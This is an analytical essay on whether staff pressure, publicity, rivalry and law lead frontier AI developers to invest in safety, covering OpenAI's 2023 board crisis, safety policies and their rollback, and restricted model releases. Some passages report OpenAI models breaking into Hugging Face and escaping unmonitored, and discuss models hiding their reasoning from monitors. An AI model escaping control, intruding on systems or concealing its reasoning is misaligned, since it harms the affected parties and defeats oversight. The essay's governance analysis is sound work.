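OpenAI's employees won the largest staff victory at any frontier developer in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman on the 17th, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three senior researchers resigned within about a day, according to The Verge's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023). Over 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

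Conditions strongly favored the employees' threat to leave. Nearly the whole company had signed, and the demand was specific. Microsoft had offered to hire anyone who left, so those who signed risked little by leaving. Meeting the demand also did OpenAI far less harm than losing its workforce would have.

But the staff used this power against a board whose job included restraining the company, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats. Money was one likely motive, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. Employees may also have been loyal to Altman or thought that nobody would benefit if the company collapsed. Aleksander Mądry, one of the first three researchers to resign, led OpenAI's work on evaluating AI risks, so the revolt did not simply pit capability researchers against safety researchers.

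Strong bargaining power among staff leads to more safety work only if most of them want it. A director who is thinking of removing a reckless chief executive now has to ask whether the employees would leave too.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within about a week, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the promises.

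This is among the clearest cases of publicity changing what an AI developer does. The agreements had existed for years, and OpenAI dropped them within days of their exposure. No new law, accident or move by a rival otherwise explains the timing. Reporters had documents, so OpenAI could not dismiss the story as one person's opinion, and the blame fell on OpenAI alone. Outsiders could also ask former employees whether the company had released them from the agreements.

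The concession also required very little of OpenAI. If OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's shares, promising not to do so cost it no money. The promise also used no compute and delayed no model, so it didn't help rivals get ahead. The agreements had been useful mainly for keeping criticism quiet, and once they became public they drew criticism themselves. Keeping them would also have worried employees and recruits who were counting on OpenAI shares as part of their pay. With *D* close to zero, even moderate pressure was enough, so the case is poor evidence that publicity could win a concession that required a developer to give up much money, compute or time.

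The change may still have helped safety indirectly by letting more people speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reproduced. They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them. Only seven of the 13 gave their names, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Senators took up the issue in a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, that asked OpenAI to describe its whistleblower channels and its rules against retaliation.

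### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July, was the largest joint statement on safety that the industry's staff had yet made, but it drew far less attention than Jacob Coxon's resignation. Its signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

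Counts of signatories differ because people kept signing. A copy of the list made on the first day has 1,134 names (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The statement's site later showed 1,171, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 at the start of August. Jasmine Wang, then a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, later counted 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

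Many company leaders signed the statement, including Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

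The statement seems to have put little pressure on the signatories' employers. The signatories addressed the government, asked their companies for nothing and didn't threaten to leave. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement the same day. The companies could easily agree to it because the government would have to carry out the request. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, but the statement itself didn't ask for that.

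Meta may be an exception. It declined to comment on the statement, though its chief AI scientist, a vice-president of AI research and its director of alignment and risk had all signed it. In October, The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* listed Mark Zuckerberg among the executives who still wanted to move at full speed. Unlike Anthropic's signatories, who agreed with their chief executive, Meta's therefore probably disagreed with theirs.

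The modest request helps explain why so many people signed. As thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the careful wording let people sign if they wanted the option of slowing down later, even if they didn't want to slow down yet or disagreed about the danger. Some signatories had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

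Critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that developers could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The race models explain why no developer would stop alone, as does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But each developer could still have paid for more safety work without waiting for a government to act.

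The statement probably had more effect on what employees knew about each other. Schulman valued it for establishing "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a firm that sees its rival's chief scientist sign has some reason to raise its estimate of *p*, the chance that the rival will cooperate. Employees also learned that many colleagues shared their worries, which makes those worries less risky to raise. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous, although several of their bosses had signed.

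### The dismissal of three safety researchers

About two months later, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation.

All three wanted researchers to still be able to read a model's chain of thought, the notes in which it works through a problem before answering. Investigators had used these notes to find out how OpenAI's models carried out the break-in. Some newer designs could let models reason for longer while writing less down, which might make them more capable but harder to monitor. Balesni wrote a proposal for developers to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

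On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account republished in Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

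The researchers say the company gave them different reasons, none of them in writing:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that it was because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni says the company told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it.
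- Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had received that access for recruiting, had asked OpenAI to remove it, and had reported it herself when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

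OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a 9 October note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It later said that Signal was not an approved app, that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

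The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. The leak investigation explains the timing better than the researchers' objections do, because they had been objecting for months. But an investigation can give managers a reason to remove people they already find difficult. OpenAI could support its account by publishing more detail or showing the file to an independent reviewer, though it may have legal reasons not to.

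The dismissals can discourage other staff whichever account is true, because employees respond to what they think happened. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but such fear would be reasonable if staff can't tell which conversations might get them fired. Scarce skills also don't always protect people. OpenAI was willing to lose three experienced safety researchers at once, perhaps because it valued its secrets more than their skills or no longer trusted them.

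In a letter on 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside safety organisations. According to thezvi, they also wanted clear rules about such contact. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. thezvi pointed out that the company would have said this whether or not it was sincere, and suggested judging it by whether it wrote those rules.

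OpenAI continued outside evaluation, which the three had feared it would abandon. Later in October it announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic had just told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Such a rule limits what evaluators learn but makes clear to employees what they can safely discuss.

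Balesni's proposal would have been difficult to win even without the dismissals. A developer that gave up hidden reasoning alone might fall behind one that didn't, so its staff would be asking for a large sacrifice. OpenAI's leaders agreed that keeping models readable needed a commitment from the whole industry. Employees at several companies would probably have to press for it together.

### Unease without a demand

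On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* relayed that several feared executives would put profit first and had become "out of touch" with the danger.

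OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Neither company promised anything new. The employees had not published a shared demand, so managers had nothing to accept or refuse. Two dozen anonymous sources also can't show how common these views are among thousands of staff.

Representative Greg Casar responded to the report by saying the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. If Congress called them to testify, they could describe specific failures under their own names, and the companies would find it harder to respond with general assurances.

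### Shares and automation

Many employees own shares, so they would bear part of the cost of slowing down. If a training delay cut a developer's value by 5 per cent, someone with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000. A holding of that size is realistic. In July 2026, many OpenAI and Anthropic employees were about to become worth tens of millions of dollars or even billions, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time on the morning Axios published its report. The fall could have had many causes, but employees could see that bad news about safety might also reduce their savings.

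Once employees can sell their shares, wealth can have the opposite effect. An employee with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign or risk dismissal, while one whose shares have not yet vested has a strong reason to keep quiet. Guggenheim reports that staff were already looking for ways to give money away, and some of that money could fund safety work outside the companies. So shares probably restrain employees most in the years before they can sell them.

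Automation is a more lasting threat to staff's bargaining power. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers go on strike. Output falls by about 30 per cent if people do all the research, but by only 15 per cent if AI does half of it and keeps running during the strike. The loss would be larger if the strikers were the AI's supervisors, but a company that needs only a few supervisors can choose ones who agree with its plans. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought that shrinking workforces had already made it harder to repeat the Maven campaign.

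In March 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a government-commissioned report for which worried staff at frontier developers had spoken privately. Many held back from going public because they expected to lose their influence over later, more important decisions. Waiting made sense if their influence would last. But the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* expected AI to take over much of the research soon, and by the time those decisions arrive, a developer may no longer need the staff who waited to object.

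## Whether rivals copy safety measures and pay for them

If AI takes over much of the research and staff lose their bargaining power, developers will need another reason to pay for safety. Anthropic has long argued that competition can provide one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a "race to the top", in which a company that is careful and still succeeds pushes its rivals to become more careful. The aim is to make safety "something on which AI companies compete", as Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

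The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders can see that a company has adopted a safety measure.
2. Customers, recruits, investors or governments reward the company for it, or punish companies that lack it.
3. Rivals can copy the measure without falling behind.
4. The copies protect people about as well as the original.

Suppose a measure costs a company 1, and a company that visibly lacks it loses sales worth 3 to a rival that has it. Each company then gains or loses:

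| | Rival adopts the measure | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts the measure | −1 | 2 |
| Company does not | −3 | 0 |

Each company does better by adopting the measure whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. But if a weaker version costs 0.2 and looks the same to outsiders, the rival will adopt that version, and the company that started the race can save 0.8 by weakening its own. Each company would also be better off by 1 if both dropped the measure, because neither would lose customers to the other. A race to the top can therefore reverse if outsiders stop checking the measures or if the companies drop them together.

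### The spread of frontier safety policies

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a later version, Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to add stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model.

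Anthropic hoped that rivals would introduce policies like its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that these would become industry standards or shape new laws, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Both happened to some extent. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such policies by the next summit, in February 2025. By March 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had one, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI.

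Anthropic's example was one of several reasons other developers published safety policies. Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's. But the evaluator METR had also been promoting such policies, and the British government asked leading developers to publish them before its summit in November 2023. Meta and xAI published theirs only in February 2025, nearly a year and a half after Anthropic, as the Seoul deadline arrived.

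Rivals may have copied working safeguards as well as written policies. Anthropic built classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, to meet its own rules on chemical and biological weapons. It turned them on for the relevant models in May 2025 and says some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Introducing classifiers is stronger evidence of investment in safety than publishing a policy, because classifiers take staff and compute to build and run. However, this is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and a rival worried about biological weapons might have built classifiers anyway.

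OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development too for those with "Critical" capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it had tighter security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI seems to have been acting on the stricter rule, but the pause came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, so it might have happened without any written rule.

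The policies differ most in who can stop a release. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, recommended changes to each developer's policy or its governance. The recommendations point to these gaps:

| Developer | Gap in the policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It describes some danger thresholds in words instead of numbers |
| OpenAI | Executives can override the internal safety group |
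| Google DeepMind | It is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement |
| Meta | It has no mechanism for auditing the company's compliance |
| xAI | No procedure links a crossed threshold to a decision about release |

A threshold without a procedure is close to the cheap copy in the example. xAI has a policy, as its rivals do, but it does not require the company to hold back a dangerous model. Some companies had not even produced a policy. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai, both made the Seoul promise, but more than a year after the deadline the index still recommended that they publish a full policy.

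### The retreat

Companies may also have copied each other's exceptions. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened this to let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI introduced its adjustment clause, which also makes its standards depend on a competitor's, the following April, though it may not have got the idea from Anthropic.

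OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond to changes elsewhere in the industry. Before relaxing any safeguard, the company would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The public admission is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check it, while OpenAI judges the others for itself.

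Even with these conditions, the clause ties a careful company's standards to those of the least careful company in the field. Suppose a developer has four main rivals, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of releasing a high-risk system without proper safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. If several developers have similar clauses, one such release could allow all of them to relax their standards at once.

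The same update removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that this made previously mandatory testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. But the update also required more detailed reports on OpenAI's safeguards.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) called this one of the most dramatic policy shifts in the industry. Anthropic gave three reasons:

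- Its tests often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out calling the risk low but did not prove it was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

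Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). This argument fits the race models. It is a problem for the idea of a race to the top, because Anthropic had expected its example to raise its rivals' standards, but two and a half years later it said those standards were too low for it to keep its own promise.

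Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but came to see more merit in it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused anyway, and that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They also noted that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The company began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, but it grades its own progress on the goals, and the reports need outside review only in narrow circumstances.

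Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will add more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because two companies that match each other will stay as strict or as lax as they began. Two that start out lax will stay lax even if each would gladly do more if the other did too.

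One new clause does favour a race to the top. Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better and costs about the same. The cost condition excludes more expensive safeguards, which are the hardest to get companies to adopt. Anthropic would also have to know which safeguards its rivals use, and they publish little about them.

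By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. That decision cannot explain all of these changes, because OpenAI's clause came ten months before it. Competition could have led each company to make its change independently.

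The retreat does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. It was the main complaint of the campaigners who opposed the company's share sale in November, but the sale still broke records.

### What the law requires whatever rivals do

Laws now require some of what the original policies contained, even when a developer's competitors are careless. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risks and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its Code of Practice describes how they can comply.

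Williams and Freund say that the voluntary policies served as a foundation for all three laws, which may be the most durable result of Anthropic's policy. In the example, a law has the same effect as customers who always notice a missing measure, but it does not depend on their attention. The Future of Life Institute noted that five developers, including xAI, published or updated fuller policies as legal deadlines approached.

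California's law can stop a developer from secretly ignoring its safety policy, but the developer can still adopt a weak one. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them later, as long as it publishes the new policy and its reasons. A fine of $1 million is also trivial for a company that raises tens of billions.

Companies can also keep their stricter promises outside the documents that the law covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. According to that document, the Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. The adjustment clause is in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

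### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Publishing a policy costs little money, so a better test is whether rivals copy a measure that reduces their sales. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, because criminals and spies could use it for hacking. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for such dangers, said the company "did not feel comfortable" with a general release, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s latest AI model could let hackers carry out attacks faster*.

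Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, according to its *Project Glasswing*. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were also among the partners, so some of Anthropic's competitors could use a model that ordinary customers could not buy.

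OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019, when it withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. It released larger and larger versions over nine months and found little of the harm it had expected. The industry did not adopt the practice, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Companies instead tested models and added safeguards before release, which let them keep selling their models.

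This time a competitor responded within a week. On 14 April OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, only to vetted specialists. But OpenAI was not simply copying Anthropic, since it had begun its vetted-access programme in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, as The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* acknowledges.

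Anthropic restricted access to its whole model, while OpenAI kept selling its general model with safeguards and restricted only a version that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that identity checks can open these tools to thousands of people. AFP's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model* contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations Anthropic chose.

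Events over the next few months show how far the restraint spread:

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview, for selected organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber, for vetted security specialists |
| Late April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5, for the public |
| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, for the public |
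| 26 June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, for customers approved by the US government |

The most relevant case is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public about two weeks after Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview. Tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic later wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-level model generally. OpenAI evidently either disagreed or thought its own model was less dangerous.

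If OpenAI's safeguards worked, Anthropic may have given up sales by being more cautious than necessary. If they did not, hackers could use GPT-5.5 for much of what Anthropic was trying to prevent. Either way, Anthropic achieved less by giving up sales than it would have if OpenAI had done the same. Software companies still had a head start in fixing the flaws that Mythos found.

Anthropic's own restraint lasted about two months. In June it released Fable 5 with a system that passes risky questions to a weaker model, and charged twice as much as for its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The release didn't break a promise, because Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards. But it must have been under strong commercial pressure to judge those safeguards good enough.

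A race to the top depends on developers being rewarded for safety measures, but the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models instead. Days after the June release, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI met far less political resistance when it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that month to rival Mythos, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Other developers could conclude that it is safer to say less about what their models can do.

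A few days later, the administration treated the two companies more alike. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers and let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. OpenAI agreed but said that such a process should not become permanent. In April, when it had only Anthropic's example to follow, OpenAI had declined to withhold a general model. It restricted GPT-5.6 Sol in June at the government's request.

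### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

Rivals that copy a safety measure still have to commit resources to it. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged a fifth of that year's compute to the work. The pledge was specific and easy to report, which made it a good candidate for a race to the top, but no other frontier developer publicly matched it at the time.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never come close to delivering the computing power it had promised its Superalignment team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits the public complaint about compute from Jan Leike, who had co-led the team.

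OpenAI's wording makes it hard to prove that the company broke its promise. The team lasted about 10 of the pledge's 48 months. Even if OpenAI had spread the compute evenly, it would have provided only about a fifth of it by then. It never published a schedule, so it could have left most of the compute to the final year. It had also pledged the compute to a research problem, so closing the team did not formally end the pledge, which runs until July 2027.

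OpenAI's growth has made the pledge much easier to keep. If its compute has doubled every year since 2023, the promised amount is now only 2.5 per cent of the total. In September 2026, long after the researchers who needed the chips in 2023 had left, the company said it had shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its compute towards safety. That would be more than the promised amount, though "safety" covers much more than controlling superintelligent AI.

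A promised share of current compute would not shrink in this way, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has written a minimum into its safety policy. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would have been a fairly cheap way to make the goals more credible.

### Counting the people

Staff numbers are the obvious alternative to compute figures. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Glass.ai found a few hundred of them. If the number was 300, they would make up 2.7 per cent of the 11,000 employees at the four companies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

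Anthropic replied that its ordinary teams do safety work too, and counting that work could make a large difference. If the other 10,700 employees spent an average of 5 per cent of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of 535 full-time staff and nearly triple the total.

The reply has some support. A count of safety job titles falls when a company breaks up a separate team, even if its members go on doing similar research elsewhere, as some of OpenAI's Superalignment researchers did. Engineers who build systems for monitoring models may not have "safety" in their titles either.

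A company that says its ordinary teams do safety work should be able to say how much of their time goes to it, and what those teams would stop doing if the company did not care about safety. A count can still be useful even if the total is wrong. If the same researchers repeated the same search every year, a sharp fall at one company would be worth explaining.

Published papers are easier to count than staff, but the share that deals with safety is an imperfect measure of a company's priorities because it also depends on what the company allows its researchers to publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish on the risks of human-level AI, and of the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. The share could therefore fall because a company did less safety research or published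 less of it, and it could rise because the company stopped publishing its capability research to keep it from rivals.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the closest thing to a regular public rating of AI developers. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety policies and governance. They used public documents and a questionnaire the institute sent to the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

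The grades below for the five main developers come from the Future of Life Institute's latest scorecard and, for 2024, from an article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The top score is 4.3.

| Developer | 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
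| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |

Every company received its lowest or nearly its lowest grade on "existential safety", which covers its plans for keeping control of AI that surpasses people. The highest grade in that area was a D+. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek received some of the worst possible grades in the previous edition.

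Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Such a panel may grade more harshly than another would, which matters more for judging how safe a company is than for comparing companies. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who publish their models so that others can adapt them and add their own controls. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

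The four companies that did not answer the questionnaire, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received the four lowest scores. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, but not answering also gives the experts less to credit. The index therefore measures openness as well as safety. It hardly measures spending, since a developer could raise its grade by publishing a better policy without hiring anyone.

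Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that few had wanted to take part at first. Five of the nine companies took part this time. This suggests that some developers care about their grades, which a race to the top requires. But Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and he gave no example of a company that had spent more on safety because of it.

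The grades do not clearly improve after a scandal. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment between the last two editions but kept its C+, perhaps because its new risk reports made up for it. xAI's grade fell from D to F after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people and several countries opened investigations in early 2026. OpenAI's grade rose between 2024 and December 2025, after the Superalignment resignations, but Anthropic's and Meta's grades also rose, and neither company had lost a comparable team. The latest edition uses evidence up to 3 June, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

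By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI's safety staff shrank around the time of the May 2024 scandal. The resignations were part of that decline, so the count is poor evidence of how the company responded to the publicity. Nobody has published a comparable count for OpenAI's rivals before and after that month.

The best-documented increase in spending followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's new system checks all text that a covered model produces and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI now requires the system in the later training of all its most capable models. It had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By then, OpenAI had had a safety policy for more than two and a half years. The break-in brought terrible publicity, but it also revealed a technical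 weakness that OpenAI would have needed to fix even if the break-in had stayed secret.

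## Whether the September 2026 resignation changed what companies did

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the best test so far of whether a departure can change what AI developers do. Far more people saw it than had seen any earlier warning of its kind. Four days later, on 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies he had accused, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. By December, some of those evaluators had started, and Anthropic had postponed a training run.

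But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, staff across the industry had published a joint appeal about pacing, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Any of these could have led to the same promises.

### What Coxon and his colleagues said

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of different failings, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. More safety research wouldn't fully answer his complaint about Anthropic, because the company would have to race less.

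Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly supported much of what he said. Marks, speaking only for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the companies' decision to keep building.

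Some accounts wrongly say that Hubinger also resigned, but Nolan describes both him and Marks as current employees. Accounts also conflict about another researcher, Joe Benton. He had apparently already left Anthropic, so his views are poor evidence of dissent among its remaining staff.

Coxon worked on training models, not on safety, so Anthropic lost little or no safety work when he left. Unlike Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI, Coxon's departure left no gap in safety work for rivals to fill, so even a small increase in that work would have been a net gain.

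### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

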